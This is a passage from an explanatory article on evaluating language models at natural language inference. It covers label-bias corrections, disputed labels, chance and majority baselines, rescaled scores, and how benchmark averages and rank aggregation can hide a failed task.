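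Batch calibration can go wrong on an unbalanced test because it treats any excess of one label as bias. Suppose 80% of the pairs are entailments and a model always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. The model has no bias, but its average log probability is much higher for "entailment" than for the other label. The correction would raise the threshold for "entailment" to 79%, so the model would wrongly reject any entailment to which it gave a lower probability. RBCorr avoids this by balancing its sample, but it needs labelled examples to do so.

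### What correction recovers

Bhatt and Ivanova tested 12 models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Half were instruction-tuned and half were their untuned counterparts. The ten datasets had equal numbers of each label. They included SNLI, MNLI and bAbI, a set of simple reading questions such as whether Julie is in the bedroom after she has travelled to the park. Bhatt and Ivanova repeated each correction with 100 different samples to check that the choice of sample didn't matter.

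These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with two solved examples in the prompt. The bias figure is the total variation distance from the true label shares.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, bAbI | 59.0% | 87.9% | 0.410 | 0.009 |
| Tuned, bAbI | 86.6% | 88.7% | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| Untuned, SNLI | 49.0% | 54.4% | 0.333 | 0.111 |
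| Tuned, SNLI | 53.4% | 57.1% | 0.305 | 0.101 |
| Untuned, MNLI | 49.2% | 59.1% | 0.331 | 0.117 |
| Tuned, MNLI | 59.7% | 64.4% | 0.221 | 0.117 |

On bAbI, the untuned model gave the same answer to 91% of the questions and scored 59.0%. Correcting for label bias added 28.9 points and brought it within a point of the tuned model, so label bias accounts for most of what looks like a reading failure. It also accounts for nearly all of the tuned model's original 27.6-point lead, which means that tuning had mainly made the model's answers more balanced on this dataset.

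On SNLI, by contrast, the correction removed two thirds of the tuned model's bias but raised its score only 3.7 points, from 53.4% to 57.1%. The original score was already well above chance, but the corrected one is still ten points below what fastText scored from the hypotheses alone. Label bias therefore explains little of this shortfall.

The remaining errors don't necessarily show inability, because the entailment prompt was awkward in other ways. The model had to answer 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral or 2 for contradiction, and the two solved examples showed an entailment and a contradiction but no neutral pair. A model that confuses the codes will make errors that a fixed shift can't undo. When Dikaios and colleagues gave the tuned Llama 3.1 8B label words and one solved example, it scored 68.9% on MNLI, which is higher than even its corrected score here.

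For GPT-3, the size of the gain also depended on the dataset. Zhao and colleagues' correction raised the 175-billion-parameter model's zero-shot accuracy on CB from 30.4% to 48.2%, still one pair short of the majority baseline. With four solved examples, it raised accuracy from 45.2% to 60.7%. On RTE, the correction never changed the model's average by more than two points.

A label-bias correction developed for one prompt or model seldom works for another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. 65 of 624 transfers between prompts succeeded, as did 105 of 1,008 between models of the same family and 200 of 912 between datasets. On average, the transfers between prompts and between models left accuracy unchanged and slightly increased bias. Label bias therefore depends on the model, prompt and dataset together,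 and a model that shows none under one prompt may still show it under another.

### Corrections that lower the score

A poor estimate of a model's label bias can make a good model look incapable. Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on the small version of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model of undisclosed size, with one solved example per label in the prompt. The table gives accuracies averaged over five choices of examples.

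| Dataset | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 81.2% | 56.9% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| CB | 45.7% | 29.6% | 65.7% | 78.2% |
| MNLI | 68.5% | 60.1% | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| RTE | 80.9% | 79.8% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| ANLI R1 | 46.2% | 42.5% | 40.3% | 59.8% |
| WiC | 50.7% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 61.1% |

Contextual calibration lowered the score on all of these datasets and brought QNLI close to chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that "N/A" is not an empty input when a task has two texts. If both are "N/A", the model may predict entailment because they are identical, so its answer reflects that match as well as its label bias. Random words in both places can also happen to seem related.

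On CB, the same model could score 20 points below the majority baseline or 28 points above it, depending on the correction. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing sentences. Like GPT-3, PaLM 2 scored near chance on WiC, but batch calibration raised its score by ten points, so label bias caused part of the low score, at least for that model.

Fei and colleagues found that contextual calibration also lowered scores outside entailment. On three sets of tweets, it cut the average macro-F1 of GPT-J 6B from 56.0 to 30.9 when the prompt had no solved examples. It also cut the score of an instruction-tuned GPT-3 from 64.1 to 56.7 when the prompt included instructions, while domain-context calibration raised that score to 68.1. But on CB, both methods lowered the untuned GPT-3's score of 53.7, to 49.0 with contextual calibration and 51.1 with domain-context calibration.

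Even a better estimate doesn't help with every task. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests on MMLU's four-option questions, contextual calibration lowered the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points, depending on the subject. RBCorr changed it by less than one point. The model had shown little bias on these questions, so a correction could do little good and could easily lower accuracy.

### Other ways a prompt can be unfair

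A prompt can also be unfair if it doesn't make the task clear. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six untuned models: Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models. The models chose among lettered answers on SNLI, MNLI, HANS, the third round of ANLI, and αNLI, a two-option test of which event better explains a short story.

Without solved examples, every model did poorly on everything except αNLI. One example improved performance significantly, three or four helped further, and the gains levelled off at about ten. A single example can't teach a model to judge entailment, so it must mostly have shown these models how to use an ability they already had. Untuned models especially need such a hint, and the effect may be smaller after instruction tuning.

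Adding examples to a prompt doesn't always help immediately. Phi-4-mini's performance collapsed with one example and recovered with 15. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) tested several models of roughly 8 billion parameters or fewer on 42,000 prompts from an artificial entailment task about negation. Phi-4-mini did well there without any examples, and Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 also followed the task reliably, but Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered "T", for true, to nearly every prompt.

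Despite this result, Gemma 2 may be able to judge entailment, since Gemma 2 9B was the best of Dikaios and colleagues' five models on MNLI, even with no examples in the prompt. The artificial task may require something that MNLI doesn't, or its prompt may not suit Gemma 2. Other models could do the task with the same prompt, but the prompt may have suited them better.

The scoring can also be unfair. The clearest case is T0, whose average was below chance but rose above chance when the model was restricted to permitted answers.

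### Whether the labels are right

Even with a fair prompt, a score is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. The labels in SNLI and MNLI are majority votes among five people, and some votes were close. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI and 1,599 MNLI development-set pairs on which only three of the five had agreed. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers all 1,532 items in αNLI's development set.

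The researchers screened their online workers because a hundred answers would be no better than five if they were careless. Each worker had to get five easy pairs right before starting, a test that about 40% of applicants failed, and then practised on 10 to 12 more. After that, one pair in ten was a hidden check with a known answer, and the system blocked workers whose accuracy on these checks fell below 75%.

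The new majority label differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original label is entailment, but 93 of the 100 new labels were neutral. On other pairs, no label is clearly right. For example, 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral when asked whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

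These are the most doubtful pairs. The changed labels make up 3.8% of SNLI's whole development set and 5.1% of MNLI's. Any errors among the pairs that Nie and colleagues didn't recheck would add to these figures.

Errors at that rate lower a good score slightly but can't produce a near-chance one. Suppose a model judges 90% of pairs correctly, and a share e of the labels is wrong, independently of the model's own mistakes. With three labels, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, its measured accuracy is

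0.9 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × e ÷ 2

If 5% of the labels are wrong, the model's score is 85.8%. Two thirds of the labels would have to be wrong to bring the score down to 33.3%.

A mix-up in the label codes could reduce a perfect model's score to chance. If a scoring program swaps two of three equally common labels, the model gets credit only for the third and scores exactly 33.3%. This is a real risk, since *RBCorr* lists its label digits in one order in the main text and in another in the prompt. However, its models scored too far above 33% for the scoring to have used the wrong order.

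Scores can also fall sharply when a test consists of pairs whose labels people dispute. Nie and colleagues sorted SNLI and MNLI pairs by how far a group of annotators agreed on them, then tested nine models trained on the two datasets, including BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, where some models did no better than the baseline. When a second group of 100 annotators labelled 200 of the MNLI pairs, their majority label matched the original on 66% of pairs and the first group's majority on 86%. On the full set of these MNLI pairs, the larger RoBERTa model matched 67% of the original labels but only 64% of the first group's majority labels. It had trained on labels of the older kind and may have picked up some of their quirks.

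### Which models do disputed labels hold back?

Disputed labels matter most for strong models. Madaan and colleagues reviewed 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found all of them at least partly open to interpretation. In one, the premise is that you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The model answered neutral, as did 31 of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators, but the other 69 chose contradiction, the original label. In another, the model and 66 annotators chose entailment, but the original label is neutral.

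The sample is small, and the pairs printed in the paper come from ChaosNLI, which includes pairs because they are ambiguous. If the other pairs also come from ChaosNLI, it isn't surprising that they were found open to interpretation. That finding also doesn't show that the model was right, since the annotators leaned clearly against its answer on the Cuba pair.

Comparing models of different sizes is more informative. Madaan and colleagues scored each model on the ChaosNLI pairs twice, once against the original labels and once against the new majority labels.

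| Model (untuned) | MNLI pairs, original labels | MNLI pairs, new labels | SNLI pairs, original labels | SNLI pairs, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |

The majority baseline on the MNLI pairs is 45.1% with the original labels and 46.3% with the new ones. The better labels raised the 70-billion-parameter model's score by ten points but barely raised the smallest model's, which stayed about five points above the baseline. The smallest model's weakness on these pairs must therefore have a cause other than poor labels.

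Even the new majority labels don't distinguish a vote of 51 to 49 from a unanimous one, so Nie and colleagues also compared each model's probabilities with the distribution of the 100 votes. They used a distance that is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On the MNLI pairs, two groups of people were 0.07 apart. The nine models were all about 0.31 from the human votes, slightly worse than giving each label a probability of one third. In 2020, larger models did no better than smaller ones on this measure, but Madaan and colleagues found that larger Llama and Mistral models came closer to the human votes than smaller ones, though none came as close as a second group of people.

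### Where current models stand

Current models score well above chance on the standard entailment tests. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran their tests in November 2026, without solved examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on complete, undamaged text. The last two columns cover their newly written pairs. The ANLI figures are averages over the three rounds.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, cues avoided |
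|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 88.8% | 77.9% | 98.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 88.9% | 91.3% | 75.2% | 100.0% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% | 98.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 90.6% | 61.6% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 80.9% | 55.6% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
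| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 87.0% | 51.4% | 98.2% | 94.6% |

The lowest score is OLMo 3 7B's 51.4% on ANLI, 18 points above chance. In 2024, none of the models that Madaan and colleagues tested scored above 70% on ANLI's third round, which is meant to be the hardest. Three of the models here score above 70% on ANLI, but their scores are not for the third round alone.

The comparison leaves out the newest flagship models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (GPT-4o dates from 2024). Much smaller models pass these tests by a wide margin, so there is little reason to expect the flagships to score near chance.

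Several models score far lower on MNLI than on the new pairs in MNLI's style. Muse Glimmer scores over 30 points lower. Label bias, which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for on the new pairs, explains part of its low MNLI score. The labels probably matter too, because the experimenters kept a new pair only if every volunteer who labelled it chose the intended answer and nobody flagged it, so few ambiguous pairs can have remained. This filtering also made the test easier, and most pairs were labelled by only one volunteer. Still, scores of 93% to 98% without the usual cues show that these models can draw ordinary inferences, despite their low MNLI scores.

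Recent models can still score close to chance on narrower tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about inferences with probability expressions. Qwen3 0.6B got 54.8% right while almost always answering "yes". To expose this bias, the paper also reports a floor, which is essentially a model's accuracy on the type of question it handles worst. Random answers would give a floor of 50%, and only nine models exceeded that. Gemma 4 31B had the highest floor, at 67.5%, while two Anthropic models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, had 64.2% and 57.0%.

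### From a fair test to a missing ability

Even if premises 2 and 3 hold, the conclusion is broader than the score supports, because "entailment" covers many kinds of inference. OLMo 3 7B is right on 89% of MNLI pairs and 51% of ANLI pairs, and a model that handles everyday inferences may fail on probability expressions. A near-chance score on one dataset supports a claim only about the inferences in that dataset.

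A near-chance score rules out more ability on a large test than on a small one. A model with a true accuracy of 60% on pairs like those in CB would do no better than the majority baseline (28 of the 56 validation pairs) about 8% of the time. MNLI's matched development set has 9,815 pairs, so a score at chance there leaves room for a true accuracy only about one point above chance.

A single training run can mislead in the same way. In 2022, Talman and others published a score of 47.3% on RTE for a RoBERTa model trained on text without nouns and tested on complete text. That is 131 of 277 pairs, the same score a model would get by always giving the rarer label. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the experiment with three random starting points, the models averaged 62.9%. The original run had probably collapsed to one label, and its score did not measure what such a model can learn.

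Some near-chance scores probably do reflect a lack of ability. Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama 3-style models from scratch on the same 2 trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training, with four solved examples in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter model pulled ahead early on most of the datasets, while the 8-billion-parameter model never rose above chance on SNLI, MNLI or HANS. The prompts, labels and training text were the same, so the smaller model most likely had not yet learned the task. The released Llama 3.1 8B, which trained for much longer, did better, so size alone does not explain the smaller model's scores.

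### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation of a near-chance score predicts something different about the model's answers and about which changes would raise the score.

| Explanation | What the answers look like | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Label bias | One label is much more common in the answers than in the test, with high recall on it and low recall elsewhere | A suitable bias correction, or different label words or solved examples |
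| Format failure | Many replies are not permitted answers, and the score may be well below chance | Limiting the output to permitted answers, or accepting other wordings of them |
| Bad labels | Errors gather on pairs that people dispute, and strong models share them | New majority labels, or a test limited to pairs on which people agree |
| Inability | Errors are common even on pairs that people find clear, and "entailment" is no more probable on true entailments than on other pairs | None of these changes, although other models do well on the same test |

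Several of these problems can affect the same model. Label bias and disputed labels probably both lower Muse Glimmer's MNLI score. Fixing one problem may also reveal another, as when a model starts giving permitted answers but always answers "yes".

Evidence that a model lacks an ability therefore comes mostly from ruling out other explanations for its score. GPT-J's result on RTE is a fairly good example. With eight solved examples, its macro-F1 was 43.1, and domain-context calibration raised it to 50.3, about what random guessing would give. Fei and colleagues used the same template for GPT-3, which scored 61.8 before calibration and 64.5 after, so the labels and template cannot have made the test impossible. GPT-J might still have done better with another template.

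## How an average over many tasks hides a failed one

A model that plainly fails at entailment can still look sound in a benchmark's published results, because most benchmarks combine their tasks into one average and a single bad score barely moves it. If a model that would otherwise score s on a task falls to the chance level b, its average over T tasks drops by

(s − b) ÷ T

A drop from 80% to 50% on one task lowers the benchmark average by 3 points if there are ten tasks, but by only 0.25 points if there are 119.

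The average drops only slightly, partly because the failed task still contributes its chance score. That score depends on the number of options, so guessing earns 50 points on a two-option task but only 25 on a four-option one. Many benchmarks also combine different metrics, so a score of 50 can be chance level on one task and a good result on another.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has seven tasks with four options per question and three entailment tasks with two options per question, and each option is correct equally often. Model A scores 80% on the four-option tasks and 50% on the entailment tasks. Model B scores 70% on all ten. A averages 71% and B averages 70%, so A ranks first, although it does no better than guessing on entailment.

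A chance-rescaled score sets the baseline to 0 and a perfect result to 1:

rescaled score = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

The table applies this to each task, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| | Seven four-option tasks | Three entailment tasks | Mean of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser, raw | 25 | 50 | 32.5 |
| Model A, raw | 80 | 50 | 71 |
| Model B, raw | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Guesser, rescaled | 0 | 0 | 0 |
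| Model A, rescaled | 73.3 | 0 | 51.3 |
| Model B, rescaled | 60 | 40 | 54 |

B now ranks first because of the division by 1 − baseline, which multiplies each raw point by 1.33 on a four-option task and by 2 on a two-option task. A's 10-point lead on each of the seven four-option tasks grows from a total of 70 points to 93, while B's 20-point lead on each of the three two-option tasks grows from 60 to 120. Subtracting the baselines doesn't affect the ranking, since it takes the same 32.5 points from both averages.

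For the same reason, each task's score has to be rescaled separately, before averaging. Rescaling only the final averages, with 32.5 as the baseline, gives A 57.0 and B 55.6. This method can never change a ranking, because it shifts and stretches every model's average in the same way.

The extra weight makes sense if each of a model's answers is either reliably correct or a random guess. If a share k of the answers are reliably correct and the rest are random guesses, the expected accuracy is k + (1 − k) × baseline, and solving for k gives the rescaling formula. By this reasoning, B's 70% means that 60% of its answers are reliably correct on the four-option tasks but only 40% on the entailment tasks. Real models don't fit the assumption neatly. A model that always rules out two wrong options of four, then picks randomly between the other two, gets a rescaled score of 33 without answering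 any question reliably. This makes B's overall lead debatable but doesn't cast doubt on A's zero on entailment.

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a more general formula from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. It rescales each score as (raw − low) ÷ (high − low), where the low value can be the score for guessing or some other score. For their own analysis of image tasks, they used the lowest and highest scores from resampling the test data. Zero on that scale is the worst result observed, which may be far above chance, so a rescaled average is hard to interpret unless its publisher states what zero means.

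### Uniform or majority baseline

The choice between the uniform-guess and majority baselines matters most when a test has unequal label shares, as WNLI does. WNLI, one of the nine tasks in the GLUE benchmark, turns puzzles about ambiguous pronouns into entailment pairs. A premise might be "The trophy doesn't fit into the suitcase because it is too large," and its hypothesis "The suitcase is too large."

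*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that no system on the GLUE leaderboard had beaten the majority baseline on WNLI as of May 2019. BERT scored 65.1%, as did BigBird, the best system at the time. Always choosing the most common label gives the same accuracy. If this accuracy is rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 100, it becomes 30 with the uniform baseline of 50% and 0 with the majority baseline.

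BigBird's average over GLUE was 83.9, and the human average that Nangia and Bowman measured was 87.1. These figures suggest that people were slightly better all round. But people scored 95.9% on WNLI, and that lead of 30.8 points on one of nine tasks adds 3.4 points to the average, more than the whole gap. On the other eight tasks, BigBird averaged 86.2 and people 85.9. (BigBird took a revised version of QNLI that may be slightly easier, so the two were about level.)

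Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues report in the SuperGLUE paper that many teams chose to submit the majority answer on WNLI. They did so because premises from the training set often recur in the development set with a different hypothesis and the opposite label, so a system that memorised its training data could score far below chance. Within a few months, new methods that generated extra training examples had raised the best WNLI score to 90.4%. A gain of that size raises a GLUE average by only 2.8 points, and someone who saw only the average could have taken it for a modest improvement across all the tasks.

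Russian SuperGLUE, a benchmark of nine tasks, had a similar problem with RWSD, its own pronoun test. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Rule-Based Heuristics in Solving Russian SuperGLUE Tasks* (Iazykova, Bystrova and colleagues, 2021) reports that always answering "false" scored 66.9%. Several BERT models, a multilingual T5 and two Russian GPT-3 models got exactly the same score, and no model on the leaderboard scored higher. Iazykova and colleagues infer from the identical scores that about half the leaderboard was probably giving the majority answer. The models may have collapsed to one label, or their developers may have submitted that answer on purpose.

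Three models on that leaderboard varied their answers and scored lower than the constant answer, at 54.5%, 63.6% and 64.9%. The lowest score was 12.4 points below the constant answer's, which reduced that model's benchmark average by 1.4 points. When a benchmark averages raw accuracies, a team can therefore rank higher by giving a constant answer than by attempting the task.

With the majority baseline, the weight 1 ÷ (1 − baseline) grows as the most common label covers more of the test. The weight is 2.9 on WNLI, but 20 on a test where one label covers 95% of the examples. A one-point change in accuracy on the second test may be noise, but it counts as much as ten points on a balanced two-option task. Macro recall avoids this problem because its baseline is always 1/k for k labels.

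### Scores below the baseline

The 54.5% score on RWSD rescales to 9 if the baseline is uniform random guessing and to −37 if the baseline is always choosing the most common label. A benchmark that rescales its scores must either keep negative values or clip them to zero, and both choices can distort the average.

Without clipping, a format failure can sharply lower the mean. A model whose replies are all invalid gets 0% accuracy, which rescales to −33 on a four-option task and −100 on a two-option one. If Model A from the worked example answered all the entailment questions in an unrecognised format, its rescaled mean would drop from 51.3 to 21.3. With clipping, the mean would stay at 51.3, and readers could not tell the format failure from guessing.

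Clipping also slightly raises the average score of a model that guesses, because it changes negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones alone. If a guesser's rescaled score varies around zero with a standard deviation σ, its average after clipping is about 0.4σ. On RTE's 277 validation pairs, σ is about 6 points with the uniform baseline, so clipping adds about 2.4 points on average.

*CogArena*, a recent leaderboard by Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026), avoids negative scores in another way. It has AI agents take ten psychology experiments in a web browser and gives them separate scores from 0 to 1 for finishing, for accuracy compared with people, and for showing patterns of behaviour typical of people. No result can pull the average below zero, but random behaviour can earn credit. A pattern counts as 0.5 if it points in the expected direction without being statistically significant.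 Random answers will point that way about half the time, so they earn roughly a quarter of the credit available for patterns.

Fernandez and colleagues publish the score of an agent that responds at random as a "chance floor" next to the results, rather than subtracting this credit. They treat the separate scores as more informative than the total. If an agent returns nothing for a task, the leaderboard scores that task as zero, because averaging over only the remaining tasks would reward a model for skipping the ones it does badly on.

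### Adding unlike metrics

Always giving the most common answer scores an average of 47.1 on SuperGLUE, more than two thirds of the 69.0 that BERT averaged after being fine-tuned separately on each of the eight tasks. On WSC, the benchmark's pronoun task, BERT scored 64.3%, slightly below the 65.1% for always giving the most common answer, but this can't be seen from the average.

The constant answers even beat a trained system, the classifier that averages word vectors. It did respectably on CB, but its overall average was only 44.3. On MultiRC, where a system marks each candidate answer to a reading question as true or false, it scored about 30 points lower than the constant answers. Half of the MultiRC score is F1 on the label "true", which was 61.1 for the constant answers and 0.0 for the classifier.

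This difference probably has little to do with reading. If a share p of the candidate answers is true, always answering "true" gives an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p), or 61.1% when p is 44%. Always answering "false" gives an F1 of zero. The trained classifier had most likely ended up always answering "false", which would have given it an accuracy of 56%, compared with 44% for always answering "true".

A benchmark average can mix raw scores with chance-rescaled ones, because some metrics have the rescaling built in. Russian SuperGLUE has two entailment tasks with two labels each. One uses accuracy, and always giving the majority answer scores 51.3. The other uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, and the same strategy scores 0. On a balanced two-label test, a model that is equally accurate on both labels has a Matthews correlation of 2 × accuracy − 1, which is also its chance-rescaled accuracy. A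 model that gets 75% of the pairs right on both tests would therefore add 75 to the total for one and about 50 for the other.

A failed model can still score 100% on some metrics. SuperGLUE includes a diagnostic test of gender bias, written as entailment pairs that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. One of its two measures is how often a system gives both versions the same answer, so a system that always predicts the same label scores 100%. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues warn that this score is meaningless without high accuracy, and they leave it out of the benchmark's average.

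SuperGLUE weights its tasks equally for lack of a fair criterion for weighting them differently. That is reasonable, but tasks with equal weight don't have equal influence on the ranking when their scores spread over different ranges. A task on which systems score from 0 to 90 affects the ranking much more than one on which they score from 50 to 60.

### Super-NaturalInstructions

*Super-NaturalInstructions*, the source of the training tasks in Kung and Peng's experiments, is an extreme case of averaging scores across unlike tasks. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) tested models on 119 English tasks that ranged from entailment to writing titles and correcting grammar. They summarised the results as an average of ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that an output shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. ROUGE-L amounts to accuracy on tasks with one-word labels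 but gives partial credit on writing tasks. In grammar correction, a model can score highly by merely copying the input.

Super-NaturalInstructions also tests 35 tasks in languages other than English. One of its baselines copies the answer from a solved example in the prompt, which is about as accurate as guessing on classification tasks. InstructGPT is an early instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Tk-Instruct is the paper's own model, and mTk-Instruct is its multilingual version.

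| System | 119 English tasks | 35 tasks in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an example's answer | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T0, 11B | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3, 175B | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT, 175B | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| mTk-Instruct, 13B | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 62.0 | – |
| Models trained on the test tasks | 74.3 | 94.0 |

InstructGPT scored 23.6 points above the copying baseline on English tasks but only 2.5 points above it on non-English tasks, although its average scores on the two sets were almost the same. The baseline is higher for the non-English tasks because 30 of the 35 are about cause and effect, and such tasks usually have two possible answers.

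T0's average score of 32.3 is less than four points above the copying baseline, but this average may hide some of the model's ability. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspect that their prompts were too different from those T0 was trained on, which would fit the many invalid answers T0 gave in Kung and Peng's tests.

Judging by their names, 24 of the 119 English tasks are entailment tasks. If guessing earns 40 points on those, a model could average 62.0 overall by guessing on all 24 and scoring 67.6 on the other 95. Tk-Instruct probably did better than guessing on entailment, since it led the other models on every type of task. Wang, Mishra and colleagues chart, for each task, how far a smaller Tk-Instruct, with 3 billion parameters, beat the better of two copying strategies. They describe clear gains on most tasks, but the model could still have failed on a few, and those failures would not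 show in the average.

### What averages are good for

Averaging over many tasks reduces noise. To save money, Wang, Mishra and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on only 20 examples per English task. The standard error on a single two-label task is then about 11 points, which makes the result almost useless. If errors on different tasks are independent, the standard error of the average over 119 tasks is at most about 1 point. InstructGPT's seven-point lead over GPT-3 is therefore very unlikely to be luck, but 20 examples are too few to tell whether either model beats chance on RTE.

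The benefit is smaller when one test is tiny. Longjohn and colleagues give an example with three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Two models differ only on the smallest task, where one gets 15 more answers right. With equal weights, that model's average is 2.5 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200-question task, despite the 30,000 questions in the other two. GLUE and SuperGLUE both mix large tests with ones of under 200 examples.

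Averages can agree closely with human judgement. Wang, Mishra and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare several systems' outputs with the reference answers, on ten examples from each of 60 tasks. The share of each system's outputs rated at least as good as the reference correlated with its average ROUGE-L at 0.998. This is good evidence that the average ranks whole systems sensibly, at least when their scores are far apart.

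The 0.998 correlation with human ratings is not evidence about any one task. A model's scores on two tasks could be swapped, so that it failed at entailment and excelled at title writing, without changing its average. If the human ratings were swapped too, the correlation would stay at 0.998. Ten human ratings per task are also too few to check a single task.

Rankings on single tasks differ from overall rankings. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared about 55 models on SuperGLUE. The Kendall correlation between the overall ranking and the ranking on a single task averaged 0.648. This correlation is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, an average of 0.648 means that the two rankings put about 18% of pairs in opposite orders. When the researchers averaged only four of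 the eight tasks, six different models came first, depending on which four they chose.

Still, models that did badly on most tasks never reached the top five in the listed combinations, so an average is a fair way to filter out generally weak models.

Dehghani and colleagues also worry about the opposite problem, that averaging penalizes a model too heavily for failing one task when it excels at the others. Both concerns can be right. When fractions of a point separate the leading systems, a failed task can decide which one ranks first. But the average doesn't show which task was failed, and if every leading system fails it, as on WNLI, the failure doesn't affect the ranking.

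### Other ways to combine scores

One alternative is to average ranks instead of scores. The Borda count ranks the systems on each task, adds up each system's ranks and puts the lowest total first. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) recommend it in *What are the best systems?* as a quick approximation to the Kemeny consensus. That is the ordering that disagrees with the task rankings on the fewest pairs of systems in total, and finding it exactly can take impractically long when there are many systems.

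Ranking the systems on each task solves the problem of combining metrics with different scales. Colombo and colleagues give an example of three systems scored on six tasks, where lower scores are better. Most of the scores are below 5, but on one task they range from 10 to 15. That task determines the order of the systems' mean scores. The Borda count, which sums each system's ranks across the tasks, reverses that order.

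Ranks do not solve the problem of the failed task. The table compares several summaries of the worked example.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | First | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | 71 | 70 | A | Differences in chance level |
| Rescaled mean | 51.3 | 54 | B | Which task failed |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.3 | 1.7 | A | The size of each lead |
| Mean of the two groups' raw means | 65 | 70 | B | Independence from how someone groups the tasks |
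| Geometric mean of raw scores | 69.5 | 70 | B | Any distinction between models with a zero |
| Worst task, rescaled | 0 | 40 | B | Everything about the other tasks |

A has the better average rank because it wins seven tasks to B's three. Ranks ignore the size of a lead, so A's leads of 10 points count as much as B's leads of 20. Longjohn and colleagues name this as a drawback of ranks. Average ranks also depend on which other models are included. If two more models join, scoring 62 and 60 on every task, A is still first on seven tasks but drops to fourth on the other three, so its average rank is 1.9. B stays at 1.7 and moves ahead, although neither model's scores have changed.

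On real leaderboards, the choice between means and ranks has mattered less. Colombo and colleagues found Kendall correlations between the two rankings of 0.92 on GLUE, 0.91 on SuperGLUE and 0.82 on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. The same system came first either way on all three. Lower positions changed more, and the system ranked third on XTREME by mean score was sixth by the Borda count.

Another advantage they see in ranks is that a few odd tasks have little effect on the result. In a simulation with 20 systems and 20 tasks, they reversed the true order of the systems on some of the tasks. Reversing two to five tasks badly distorted the ranking by means, while their best rank-based method tolerated nine or ten. This robustness is useful when the odd tasks are faulty, but it also makes a model's failure on a sound task harder to see.

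Reporting the lowest task score exposes a failure, but with many tasks it also produces false alarms. If a model has a true accuracy of 60% on each of 119 two-option tasks and is tested on 100 examples per task, the standard error on each task is about 5 points, and the lowest score will typically be about 47%. The model would seem to have failed that task, although it is equally good at all of them. Testing it on new examples from the lowest-scoring task would usually show whether the failure was real.

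## Checks that reveal guessing and label bias

New test examples are expensive to write and label, so it makes sense to start with the answers a model has already given. Comparing scores with their baselines, calculating a confidence interval and tabulating the answers takes almost no effort. Removing the premise requires running the test once more, and trying several prompts requires one run per prompt.

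### Scores beside both baselines

The evaluator first lists each task's score next to the uniform-guess and majority baselines, which only requires counting the labels. This shows when the model has failed a task that an average would hide, and when its score only matches what it would get by always choosing the most common label. But a score below the majority baseline could come from a model that ignores the text or from one that reads it badly.

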